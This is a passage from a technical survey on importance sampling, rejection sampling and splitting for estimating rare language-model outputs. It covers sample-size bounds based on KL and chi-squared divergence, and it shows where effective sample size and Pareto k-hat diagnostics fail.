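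In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to full-sized models using only prompts and replies. They used a second, smaller model to help turn random vectors into token strings, which served as prompts, and scored each reply by its length or by how much it repeated itself. The procedure begins with 200 draws and reports the plain estimate if at least 20 are events. Otherwise it extends the first level to 1,000 draws and adds 900 for each further level. For replies of 20,000 tokens or more, it estimated a probability of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 after 1,900 calls and about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 3,700.

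In each of four configurations, the method's average over five runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. The paper makes no accuracy claim for much rarer events. It also warns that tied scores, such as when replies have the same length, can bias the estimate at each level.

The probabilities depended heavily on where the prompts came from. One Nemotron model gave over-long replies 54.5% of the time when its own vocabulary shaped the prompts and 0.9% of the time when a small Qwen model's vocabulary did. Both rates can be right because they cover different sets of prompts, so a claim that a model does something once in a thousand times is incomplete unless it specifies the prompts. The prompts here were strings of tokens that few users would type.

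All of these estimators give the user good outputs before the estimate of $p$ is finished. Importance sampling can estimate a tiny $p$ with few draws only if the proposal often produces good outputs, and splitting ends with a population of good outputs.

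## Computing how many samples a reweighted target needs

The number of draws needed to find one good output depends only on $p$. The number needed to sample from a target $\pi$, or to estimate an average under it, also depends on how the density ratio $\rho(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ varies across outputs.

Exact rejection sampling accepts one draw in $M$ on average, where $M$ is at least the largest ratio of the target's probability to the pretrained model's. With $M\ln(1/\delta)$ draws, the probability of getting at least one exact sample from the target is at least $1-\delta$. For the tilt that puts half its probability on good programs, $M$ is 500,000, so a 95% chance of getting a sample takes about 1.5 million draws.

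Sometimes $M$ is extremely large. Suppose the base model tosses 100 fair coins and the target tosses 100 coins that land heads 70% of the time. The ratio of a sequence is the product of 1.4 for each head and 0.6 for each tail, so the all-heads sequence has a ratio of $1.4^{100}$, or about $4\times10^{14}$. The target produces that sequence only about three times in $10^{16}$, so omitting it would barely change the target, but exact rejection sampling must still divide every sequence's ratio by $1.4^{100}$ to get its acceptance probability. With continuous outputs, there may be no finite $M$. If the base distribution is a standard Gaussian and the target is the same Gaussian shifted right by 1, the ratio is $e^{x-1/2}$, which grows without limit as $x$ increases.

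### Sampling from the target approximately

Block and Polyanskiy therefore ask how many draws it takes to pick one whose distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the target in total variation. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set of outputs. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probability of any set of outputs is off by at most ten percentage points.

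Their method removes from the target every output with a ratio above a threshold $M$, rescales what is left, and runs ordinary rejection sampling on it. This introduces two errors. The truncation moves the target by exactly the probability it removes, which is the coverage profile at $M$, and there is a small chance that no draw is accepted. For the coins, cutting every sequence with more than 76 heads removes about 7.5% of the target's probability and reduces the bound, after rescaling, from $4\times10^{14}$ to about 650,000.

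We can use a divergence to set the threshold. A positive quantity can't often be much larger than its average, and the average of $\rho$ under the target is $\chi^2+1$. The target's probability of a ratio above $M$ is therefore at most $(\chi^2+1)/M$, and a threshold of about $\chi^2/\varepsilon$ is enough. The KL divergence limits only the average logarithm of the ratio, so the same reasoning bounds the removed probability by roughly $\text{KL}/\ln M$, and the threshold has to be about $\exp(\text{KL}/\varepsilon)$.

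Block and Polyanskiy prove this for a whole family of divergences. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = f'(1) = 0$, and let $D_f$ be the average of $f(\rho)$ under the base model. Then the number of draws

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2}{1-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\;\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{4D_f}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

is sufficient (with a minimum of two), where $(f')^{-1}(u)$ is the point at which the slope of $f$ reaches $u$.

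- For KL, $f(x) = x\ln x - x + 1$. The slope is $\ln x$, its inverse is the exponential, and the cost is of the form $\exp(\text{KL}/\varepsilon)$, with a constant in the exponent.
- For chi-squared, $f(x) = (x-1)^2$. The slope is $2(x-1)$, its inverse is $1+u/2$, and the cost is of order $\chi^2/\varepsilon$, times a logarithm.

Both guarantees are correct, but only the $\chi^2$ guarantee is useful for planning. For the coins at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\chi^2/\varepsilon$ is about 28 million, while $\exp(\text{KL}/\varepsilon)$ is about $5\times10^{35}$.

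A cleverer selection rule cannot improve the guarantee by much when only the divergence is known. The selected output can lie in a set only if at least one draw does, so any rule based on $N$ draws gives each set at most $N$ times its base probability, which is the ceiling $Np$ applied to every set. Block and Polyanskiy use this fact to construct pairs of distributions for which every rule needs at least $\tfrac12 (f')^{-1}(D/2\varepsilon)$ draws, where $D$ is the assumed limit on the divergence. A particular target may need far fewer draws than the worst one.

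They also prove that for divergences where the slope of $f$ stays bounded, such as total variation, no number of draws is enough in general. Suppose the target follows the base model 95% of the time and otherwise returns outputs that the base model can't produce. The total variation distance between the two is only 0.05, but drawing more samples from the base model can't bring the result any closer to the target.

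Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, drop the divergence and state the cost through the coverage profile directly. If $M$ is the level at which $\text{Cov}_M$ falls to $\varepsilon$, then about $M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ draws are necessary and sufficient for approximate sampling, up to constants and logarithms. They show that estimating the normalising constant $Z$ is strictly harder. The relevant quantity there is the area under the coverage profile up to $M$, divided by $M$, and when chi-squared is finite an estimate of $Z$ within a fraction $\varepsilon$ takes about $\chi^2/\varepsilon^2$ draws. A sampler needs to see an important output once, whereas an estimator must see it often enough to measure its frequency. (Huang and colleagues apply the truncated sampler to language models, in a selection method that penalises chi-squared divergence.)

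### The exp(KL) rule for importance sampling

A well-known rule of thumb for weighted averages looks much more optimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that about $\exp(L)$ draws are necessary and sufficient, where $L$ is the KL divergence. The result requires the logarithm of the density ratio to be concentrated under the target, meaning that it usually stays close to its average, which is $L$.

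The proof that roughly $e^L$ samples are necessary is short. The average of $\rho$ under the base model is 1, so the base model produces a ratio above $a$ with probability at most $1/a$. With $N = e^{L-t}$ draws and $a = e^{L-t/2}$, the chance that any draw has a ratio above $a$ is at most $N/a = e^{-t/2}$. But if $\ln\rho$ is concentrated near $L$, almost all of the target's probability belongs to outputs with ratios above $a$. The sample then misses nearly everything the target produces, and the mean of the raw weights, which should be 1, is near zero.

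For the sufficient half, take $N = e^{L+t}$ draws and let $g$ be the quantity to average. The average absolute error is at most

$$\|g\|\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_\pi(\ln\rho > L + t/2)}\right),$$

where $\|g\|$ is the root-mean-square size of $g$ under the target. The first term comes from outputs with moderate ratios, whose weights have a small variance. The second covers outputs with larger ratios. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a matching result for self-normalised weights.

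The coin example comes from Chatterjee and Diaconis, who state it as a binomial distribution. Each coin adds $0.7\ln 1.4 + 0.3\ln 0.6 = 0.082$ to the KL divergence, which gives 8.23 for 100 coins and an $\exp(\text{KL})$ of about 3,700. The usual alternative is the variance of the weights, which depends on the average squared ratio under the base model. For 100 coins, that average is $1.16^{100}$, or about 2.8 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis conclude that using the variance can lead to unnecessarily large sample sizes.

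However, 3,700 draws are too few. In 71% of runs of that size, no draw has more than 68 heads, but the target gives more than 68 heads 63% of the time. Approximate sampling also takes far more draws. The target gives 75 or more heads with probability 16.3%, so a sampler within 0.1 of it in total variation must produce such a sequence at least 6.3% of the time. The base model does so about 2.8 times in ten million draws, so by the ceiling $Np$, reaching 6.3% takes at least 220,000 draws.

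This doesn't contradict the theorem, which fixes the sample size only on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of $\ln\rho$ under the target is 3.9 here, so one standard deviation either side of the average runs from about 80 draws to about 180,000. The error bound is loose too. Making its first term 0.1 takes 10,000 times $\exp(\text{KL})$, or 37 million draws, and the second term is still 0.67 at that point. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they did not try to find the best constants. (They use the same coins to show that a common convergence test can pass much too early.)

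### How the cost grows with length

With 200 coins instead of 100, the KL divergence doubles and $\exp(\text{KL})$ is squared, from 3,700 to 14 million. The variance figure rises from 2.8 million to about $8\times10^{12}$. *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* (2026) states the general result that if the KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, as it does when the dimensions are independent, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The spread of $\ln\rho$ grows only with the square root of the number of coins, so the KL rule becomes relatively more precise. At 1,000 coins, $\ln\rho$ has an average of 82 and a standard deviation of 12.

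The KL divergence between two language models is the sum, over positions, of the average divergence between their next-token distributions, with the preceding text drawn from the target. This holds even though tokens depend on one another, because a text's density ratio is a product of token ratios, so its logarithm is a sum. If each position contributes 0.05, $\exp(\text{KL})$ is about 150 for a 100-token text and about 70 billion for a 500-token text.

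Reweighting text during training runs into the same problem. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) notes that whole-sequence weights have severe variance when sequences are long, and that standard practice is to weight each token by its own ratio instead. This is more stable but only approximates the average under the target. *VESPO* (2026) analyses another remedy, taking the $T$-th root of the weight of a $T$-token text. Two texts with the same average log ratio per token then get the same weight whatever their lengths, although their true weights may differ by many orders of magnitude. The rooted weights describe a distribution proportional to $\pi_0^{\,1-1/T}\pi^{1/T}$, which at 500 tokens is usually much closer to the sampling distribution than to the target. Both remedies reduce variance by changing the target.

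Longer outputs do not by themselves require more samples. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) makes the same point about dimension. More samples are needed when the distributions are further apart, which tends to happen in larger spaces but does not have to. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example using paths that cross a 100-by-100 grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving only up or right. The sampler picks a direction at random at each step until it reaches an edge, after which the rest of the path is forced, and the target makes all paths equally likely. Each path has 200 steps and there are about $9\times10^{58}$ paths, but $\exp(\text{KL})$ is only about 4.5.

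Tilted targets can behave this way too. If one reward between 0 and 1 applies to the whole output, $Z$ is at least 1 and no density ratio can exceed $e^{1/\beta}$, however long the text is. Length can then matter only indirectly, if good outputs are rarer among long texts. If the reward is a sum over steps, its range grows with the number of steps, and the limit on the density ratio grows exponentially.

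### A target with half its mass on the good set

The programming prompt shows how badly the KL rule can fail. With half the target's probability on good programs, their ratio is 500,000 and that of bad programs is about 0.5, so the KL divergence is

$$\tfrac12\ln 500{,}000 + \tfrac12\ln 0.5 = 6.21,$$

so $\exp(\text{KL})$ is 500. But 500 draws contain a good program only 0.05% of the time. For nearly every run, the weighted sample consists entirely of bad programs.

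We can compute the required number of draws exactly. To come within 0.1 of the target in total variation, the procedure must return a good program at least 40% of the time. This is possible only if the draws contain one at least 40% of the time, so $1-(1-p)^N \ge 0.4$, which gives $N \approx 510{,}000$. That many draws is also enough if the procedure returns a good program when there is one and any draw otherwise.

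The KL rule fails here because it requires $\ln\rho$ to be close to its average under the target. Half the time $\ln\rho$ is 13.1 and the other half it is $-0.7$, so it is never near its average of 6.2. In the error bound of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the probability under the square root stays at one half until $N$ reaches 500 million, so the bound isn't useful for smaller $N$. The chi-squared divergence gives the right scale for the number of samples. It is dominated by the large ratio and equals $\tfrac12\times500{,}000 + \tfrac12\times0.5 - 1$, or about 250,000. Dividing by $\varepsilon = 0.1$, as in the approximate-sampling bound, gives 2.5 million, and the full formula with its constants gives 33 million.

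Block and Polyanskiy's hardest case has the same form. For $\varepsilon = 1/4$, their lower bound uses a target that puts half its probability on a set with base probability $1/(4N)$. If that base probability is one in a million, then $N = 250{,}000$.

The same calculation works for a 0/1 reward at any strength of tilt. If the target gives the good set a probability $q$, the largest ratio is $q/p$, and chi-squared plus one is about $q^2/p$. For small $p$, $\exp(\text{KL})$ is about $q^q(1-q)^{1-q}/p^{\,q}$. At $q = 0.5$ it therefore grows only with the square root of $1/p$, which is why it was so far off. With $p$ at one in a million:

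| Target's share of good programs $q$ | $\exp(\text{KL})$ | $\chi^2+1$ | Largest ratio $M$ | Draws to come within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 40,000 | 200,000 | 105,000 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 511,000 |
| 0.9 | 181,000 | 810,000 | 900,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 2.3 million |

The last row is the target conditioned on success. Its density ratio is constant on the good set, so $\ln\rho$ has no spread and all three measures agree. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for rare events in general, showing that the critical sample size under plain sampling is one over the event's probability. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) use such targets to test samplers on a small Qwen model, with behaviours whose probabilities range from one in ten to one in 100,000. They drew 50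 million responses to each of 20 prompts, so even the rarest behaviour would give about 500 exact samples from its conditional target.

If the samples come from a changed proposal that produces good outputs with probability $h$, the KL divergence from that proposal to the conditioned target is $\ln(1/h)$ plus the divergence between the target and the proposal's own good outputs. If $h = 0.5$ and the second term is 3, $\exp(\text{KL})$ is $e^3/0.5$, or about 40. Raising the success rate helps only if the proposal's good outputs remain typical of the base model's good outputs.

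### Reconciling the KL and chi-squared results

Sanz-Alonso derives lower limits on the number of draws from how unequal their weights can be. The most unequal weighting of $N$ draws puts all the weight on one of them, which gives a KL divergence from equal weights of $\ln N$ and a chi-squared divergence of $N-1$. If the target is further than that from the proposal, $N$ weighted draws can't represent the difference. With tolerances of 0.1, if $N$ is below about $\tfrac{1}{1.1}\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\text{KL}-0.1}{1.1}\big)$ or $\chi^2/1.21$, then at least half the time either the mean weight is too high or a certain test average is wrong. For the half-mass target, these limits are 236 draws from KL and about 207,000 from chi-squared. Both are valid, but the KL limit is too weak to be useful.

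Sanz-Alonso recommends chi-squared when it is finite and KL when it isn't. For the coins, his chi-squared limit is 2.3 million draws. This appears to conflict with Chatterjee and Diaconis only because the two results concern different averages. Sanz-Alonso's limit uses the average of the density ratio itself, which depends heavily on the largest ratios. The average of a bounded quantity, such as whether an answer is correct, can be much easier to estimate.

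*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) shows that, with self-normalised weights, the mean squared error for any quantity between $-1$ and 1 is at most $4(\chi^2+1)/N$, so enough draws relative to chi-squared always work. Conversely, for any fraction $a$ below 1, some bounded quantity has an error equal to the target's probability of a ratio above $a(\chi^2+1)$, with probability at least $1 - N/(a(\chi^2+1))$. For the half-mass target, this error is one half. With far fewer than 250,000 draws, the weighted sample usually contains no good programs, although they should make up 50% of it. For the coins with $a = 1/2$, the error is only 7.5 percentage points, because the target rarely produces sequences with ratios that large. Chi-squared therefore gives the right scale when a substantial part of the target has ratios of that size.

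The chi-squared divergence can also be hard to estimate reliably from samples. One example in Sanz-Alonso's 2016 paper uses a standard Gaussian proposal and a target shifted by $m$. Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula gives a divergence of $e^{m^2}-1$ for this pair, which is about 209,000 at $m = 3.5$ and implies a necessary sample size of about 173,000. The 2016 paper estimated the divergence with 100 million simulated samples and reported a necessary size of about 10,000. This was probably too low because most of the average squared ratio comes from values near 7, and a standard Gaussian exceeds 7 only about once in a trillion draws.

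Li and colleagues show a case where the two measures agree even though the event is extremely rare. They study physical systems in which small random disturbances occasionally add up to an extreme outcome, using a classical proposal, a Gaussian shifted to the most likely way for that outcome to occur. As the noise level falls, both analyses give a sample size that grows as one over the square root of the noise. For an event set with a flat boundary, the KL figure is $2/e$, or 74%, of the variance figure. In one example, cutting the noise from 1 to 0.01 lowers the event's probability from about one in 800 to $5\times10^{-203}$, but the number of draws required by the formula grows only tenfold. The spread of the log weight stays bounded here, so the KL rule's condition holds. The method needs a smooth problem with one dominant route to the event, and language model outputs have no obvious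 equivalent.

They also give an example where chi-squared is infinite but KL is finite. The original distribution is a standard Gaussian, the proposal is a Gaussian with half the variance, and the target is the original restricted to values above a threshold. The proposal's tail is so thin that the square of the target-to-proposal density ratio has an infinite average under the proposal. The KL theorem still gives a finite sample size, although the usual standard error would be meaningless.

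### Which measure to use for which aim

For the half-mass target, the budgets differ by a factor of about 50:

| Aim | What sets the cost | Approximate draws |
|---|---|---|
| One good program, 95% of the time | $p$ | 3 million |
| One exact sample from the target, 95% of the time | Largest ratio $M$ | 1.5 million |
| One sample within 0.1 in total variation | Coverage profile | 510,000 |
| The target's share of good programs, standard error 0.1 | Chi-squared | 6 million |
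| The constant $Z$, standard error 10% | Chi-squared | 25 million |

For approximate sampling, the coverage profile is the best guide because it excludes outputs that the target rarely produces. If the remaining 5% of the target in the earlier 95/5 example falls on outputs with a base probability of $10^{-100}$ instead of zero, $\exp(\text{KL})$ is about 82,000 and chi-squared is above $10^{97}$, but a single unweighted draw is already within 0.05 of the target. In a related observation about training, Chen and colleagues note that coverage can improve without the dependence on sequence length that affects average prediction error. When the profile is unknown, $\chi^2/\varepsilon$ is a safe number of samples if someone can bound chi-squared, though it may be far more than necessary.

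For estimating averages, chi-squared gives a sample budget that is sufficient and, for a pass/fail reward, usually realistic. $\exp(\text{KL})$ gives a useful order-of-magnitude estimate when $\ln\rho$ is a sum of many small contributions, but the standard deviation of $\ln\rho$ should be computed alongside it. Neither shortcut is needed for a pass/fail reward, because $p$ and the share $q$ that the target should give to good outputs determine every figure in the table.

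## Checking the weights for signs of failure

The chi-squared divergence gives a budget for a weighted average, but users rarely know its value, and samples can underestimate it badly. In practice, people look at the weights they have drawn and usually summarise them by the effective sample size (ESS):

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals $N$ when all $N$ weights are the same and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. The four toy draws with weights 1, 2, 1 and 4 have an ESS of 64/22, or about 2.9.

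If the weights are exact density ratios, their mean approaches 1 as $N$ grows and the mean of their squares approaches $\chi^2+1$, so the ESS is about $N/(1+\chi^2)$ for large $N$. This also holds when $Z$ is unknown, because multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the ESS. In the toy case $\chi^2$ is 0.33, so four draws from the base model are about as informative as three from the target.

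The phrase "worth three" is only approximate. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace the formula's derivation. The original definition compares the variance of an average over $N$ direct draws from the target with the variance of the weighted average, and both variances depend on the quantity being averaged. The derivation removes that dependence by making two Taylor approximations and dropping a remainder term. It also ignores the bias from self-normalising the weights, which can be large when $N$ is small.

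### How a useless sample gets a perfect ESS

For the target that puts half its probability on good programs, $\chi^2+1$ is 250,000. The long-run ratio of ESS to draws is therefore 4 in a million, and 1,000 draws are worth 0.004 of a sample. The formula gives something very different:

| Draws $N$ | Chance of no good program | ESS with no good program | ESS with one good program | Long-run value $N/(1+\chi^2)$ |
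|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 1.002 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 100,000 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 1,000,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% | 3,000,000 | 16 | 12 |

If the sample contains no good program, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size (ESS) is at its maximum. The ESS drops sharply when the first good program appears, so someone who reruns the sampler until the ESS is high would discard the only informative runs.

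Elvira and colleagues list the lower limit of 1 among the formula's defects, because the true value is zero when the estimator has infinite variance. They also suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the quantity being averaged before applying the formula. For the share of good programs, the formula then gives the number of good programs drawn. If none were drawn, it gives zero divided by zero, so the failure is obvious.

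The ordinary ESS also ignores which average the user wants to estimate. In one of their examples, the target and the proposal are the same Gaussian, so the ESS always equals $N$, but the relative error in estimating the probability of exceeding a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. A low ESS is not conclusive either. When they used a Gaussian proposal wider than the target, the weighted estimate of the mean could be more accurate than an estimate from the same number of direct draws from the target, even though the ESS formula can never give more than $N$. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (Elvira and Martino, 2021) still treats a low ESS as a symptom of trouble, which seems right as a working rule, but adds that a high ESS does not imply good behaviour.

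Trained samplers can also have a high ESS while missing most of the target. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) tested a proposal that exactly matched one of a target's eight well-separated clusters. The ESS was 98% to 99.6% of the number of draws, even though the proposal missed 87% of the target's probability. For neural samplers that had learned two of the eight clusters, the ESS was 91% to 97% of the number of draws, and they missed 78% to 87% of the probability. The ESS stays high in these cases because a proposal that fits part of the target well produces nearly constant weights there. A poor sampler that scatters its draws gets a low ESS, so the ESS does detect that kind of failure.

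ESS can also be accurate but unrelated to the cause of a failure. In one training run in *ScienceIDE* (2026), the mean reward rose to 0.573 and then fell to 0.078 while the ESS stayed between 95% and 98%. The weights corrected for a mismatch between the model generating the data and the copy being trained. That mismatch was small throughout, so something else caused the reward to fall.

### How weights collapse over long sequences

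ESS is more useful when the overlap worsens gradually and the draws include some of the large weights. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) weights stored responses by rank to estimate how well best-of-N would perform on school mathematics problems. At $N=1$ the ESS was 3,973, the total number of prompts. It fell to about 25 at $N=256$ and about 10 at $N=512$, where 99.5% of the prompts had zero weight. The paper restricts its main results to $N \le 256$.

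This kind of decline also occurs with long texts, as it did with long runs of coins. For $T$ independent steps with identically distributed ratios, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mean squared ratio of $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $\chi^2$ is the divergence for a single step. If each token alone would give an ESS of 99% of the draws, 500 tokens would give $0.99^{500}$, or 0.66%, so 1,000 such texts would have an ESS below seven.

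*TeamTR* (2026) trained a team of three agents built on Qwen3-8B, one after another, on competition mathematics and computed the weights needed to reuse conversations recorded before the round of updates began. After one agent's update, the effective sample size (ESS) was 42% of the number of conversations and the largest weight was 87. After two updates, the ESS was 18% and the largest weight was 312.

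Weighting each token separately delays the problem, but in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effective sample size (ESS) of the token weights fell below one half at training step 11, three steps earlier than a Gaussian model of the log ratios predicted. ESS gave a useful early warning for one model. The deviation under importance weighting began to grow at the step where ESS crossed one half, and by step 30 it was 152 times its initial level.

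Even the best token-by-token proposal can leave the weights uneven. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from a target proportional to the base model's text probabilities raised to a power $\alpha$. With the best such proposal, each step multiplies a text's weight by the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power $\alpha$. This factor doesn't depend on which token the sampler picks, but it does depend on the preceding text. With $\alpha = 2$, the factor is 0.82 for a text with two possible next tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.1 for a text with ten equally likely next tokens. After five such steps, the first text's weight is about 37,000 times the second's. Resampling during generation can even out the weights, but it reduces diversity.

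Another response is to cap the largest weights. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that training systems often do this and accept some bias as a result. Capping also makes the ESS unreliable as a check. In the example of 1,000 programs with one good one, capping the good program's weight at ten times that of a bad program raises the ESS from 1.002 to 926, but the estimated share of good programs drops to 1%, when the target's share is 50%. The ESS should therefore be calculated from the uncapped weights.

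### The estimated variance and the largest weight

A common convergence test estimates the variance of the weighted average from the same draws and stops when the estimate falls below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test cannot work in general. For every $\varepsilon$, there is a fixed sample size at which the test passes with probability at least $1-4\varepsilon$ for any base model, target and averaged quantity (provided the quantity's root-mean-square size under the target is at most 1). But the sample size needed for an accurate average can be arbitrarily large.

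The theorem matters in principle, but its bound is too large to be useful in practice. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it guarantees only that the fixed size is below about $2\times10^{303}$, and Chatterjee and Diaconis don't know whether a realistic bound is possible. They suspect that self-normalised versions of the test have similar problems, but they have no proof.

Their example with 100 coins shows the failure at ordinary sample sizes. They estimated the average of a constant 1, using up to a million draws. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small, but the exact formula gives 1.7 even at a million draws. The samples were missing most of the sequences with very large weights, so both the estimate and its estimated standard deviation were too small. On the programming prompt, 1,000 bad programs all have a density ratio of 0.5, so the estimated standard error is exactly zero, while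 the true one is about 16.

If the exact density ratios are available, their mean is a simple extra check, since it should be 1. Here it is 0.5, a correct sign that half the target is missing. This check doesn't work with self-normalised weights because their scale is arbitrary.

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different diagnostic, the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights:

$$Q_N = \frac{\max_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

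They average $Q_N$ over many repeated samples of size $N$, call the average $q_N$, and accept $N$ as large enough if $q_N$ is below a threshold such as 0.01. In a coin example with 500 repeats per sample size, this test correctly rejected small samples that had not converged. When they applied it to Donald Knuth's problem of counting the paths across a 10-by-10 grid that never cross themselves, $q_N$ was above 0.2 at 1,000 draws and tiny at 100,000. They prove that $q_N$ must become small when the estimate converges. For the converse, that a small $q_N$ implies convergence, they give a heuristic argument and a proof for certain families of distributions.

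They also give a counterexample in which the proposal picks one of $K$ points uniformly. The target gives slightly more than half its probability to the last point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The density ratio is $(K+1)/2$ at the last point and 1/2 at every other point. When $K$ is a million, these ratios match the weights in our programming example to within rounding.

For 1,000 draws, $Q_N$ is 0.001 in 99.9% of samples and about 0.999 in the rest. Its average, $q_N$, is therefore about 0.002, well below the threshold, so the test passes a sample that almost certainly contains no good program. At 100,000 draws, $q_N$ would be about 0.08, and the test would correctly fail. But estimating $q_N$ with 500 repeats takes 50 million draws, which would already include about 50 good programs.

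### The Pareto k-hat diagnostic

Even when a sample has no extreme weights, its moderately large ones may show that larger weights are likely in further draws. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest weights to estimate how heavy the tail is. From $S$ draws, the method takes the largest $S/5$ or $3\sqrt{S}$ weights, whichever is fewer, so it takes 94 weights from 1,000 draws. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tails of many distributions, to these weights. The distribution's shape parameter, $k$, describes how heavy the tail is, and its estimate is written $\hat{k}$ ("k-hat").

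A positive $k$ means that the average of the weight raised to a power is finite only for powers below $1/k$. The variance is therefore finite only when $k$ is below 0.5, and the mean only when $k$ is below 1. One of their examples uses an exponential target with rate 1 and exponential proposals with higher rates $\theta$, which have thinner tails. The tail of the weights then has $k = 1 - 1/\theta$, so a rate of 2 gives 0.5 and a rate of 3 gives 0.67.

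The method also smooths the weights. It replaces the largest ones with values expected from the fitted curve, never exceeding the largest raw weight, and this keeps estimates usable somewhat beyond $k = 0.5$. Vehtari and colleagues give $10^{1/(1-k)}$ as a rough minimum number of draws:

| $\hat{k}$ | Minimum draws | Increase in draws needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | about 5 times |
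| 0.7 | 2,200 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 100,000 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 10 billion | about 1,000 times |

Solving the sample-size formula for $\hat{k}$ gives the highest acceptable value for a sample of $S$ draws, $1 - 1/\log_{10} S$. This threshold is 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.67 for 1,000. It is capped at 0.7 because beyond that point bias dominates and the error estimates become unreliable. Stan's *pareto diagnostics*, a guide to statistical software, works through a heavy-tailed sample of 400 draws. Its $\hat{k}$ of 0.64 is slightly above the threshold of 0.62, and by the formula it would need about 560 draws. According to the guide, the usual standard error looks fine even when the true variance is infinite, because the variance computed from a finite sample is always finite.

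The diagnostic can also detect failure when the weights have finite variance. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a wide proposal for a Gaussian target in up to 1,024 dimensions. The weights were bounded in every case, so their variance was finite, but at 1,024 dimensions the bound was about $2\times10^{77}$. By 128 dimensions only a few draws had non-negligible weight, and $\hat{k}$ rose above 0.7 as the estimates failed.

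It can't do this when the weights seen so far give no sign of the larger ones. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) describes $\hat{k}$ as a local diagnostic and gives the example of an approximation that has found only one mode of a two-mode target. The ratios are constant where the draws fall, so $k$ is 0. The same problem arises with our 1,000 bad programs, because their weights are identical and have no tail to fit.

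Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge Chatterjee and Diaconis's counterexample but call such cases artificial, and report encountering none in their own applications except at very small sample sizes. Those applications were mostly statistical models with smooth densities, where weights tend to vary gradually from moderate to large. A pass/fail reward produces no moderate weights, so such cases are normal when correct answers are rare.

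### Checks to run, in order

No formula applied to the draws can fix this. Suppose a second task has the same prompt, but its reward is 0 for every program, including the good ones, so the target is the base model. In 99.9% of samples of 1,000, the two tasks have the same programs, the same rewards and the same weights up to a constant. Any diagnostic must then give the same result for both, although the sample misses half the target in the first task and none of it in the second. Telling the tasks apart requires outside knowledge or different samples.

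The first check should therefore use good outputs from elsewhere, such as programs written by a person or a stronger model. Scoring them can reveal a faulty scorer that rejects good outputs. The next step is to compute each output's probability under the sampler's exact settings. If the probability is zero, truncation or a length limit excludes the output. Otherwise, multiplying the probability by $N$ gives the expected number of copies. The last step is to add the output to the weighted sample temporarily and recompute the ESS. In the running example, adding one program lowers the ESS from 1,000 to 1.002, which proves that the draws have missed the largest weights.

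A planted output can also raise a false alarm. The all-heads sequence would sharply lower the ESS of the coin sample, although the target almost never produces it. The output's share of the target, which is its base probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$, indicates how much is missing. One good program out of ten thousand has a share of only 0.005%, so planting several dissimilar programs is better than planting one. The check misses any kind of good output that nobody thought to plant.

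*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) gives a rigorous version of planting. The logarithm of an estimated $Z$ is too low on average when all draws come from the proposal, and too high on average when an exact sample from the target replaces one of them. For the half-mass target, with weights scaled so that the true $\log Z$ is 0, the two averages are $-0.69$ and 2.8 at 1,000 draws, and $-0.04$ and 0.04 at 3 million. A large gap shows that there are too few draws. The guarantee requires an exact sample from the target, and a hand-picked program isn't one.

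The next check is to repeat the whole run with different seeds, including for any random choice that the draws share, such as the wording of the prompt. This detects estimates that depend on a few lucky draws. At a million draws per run, the estimated share of good programs is 0 in 37% of runs, 50% in another 37%, and 67% or more in the rest, so a few runs would show the problem. But at 1,000 draws per run, ten runs have a 99% chance of all giving an estimate of 0. By the $3/N$ rule, ten such runs that never hit a region show only that its base probability is probably below 3 in 10,000.

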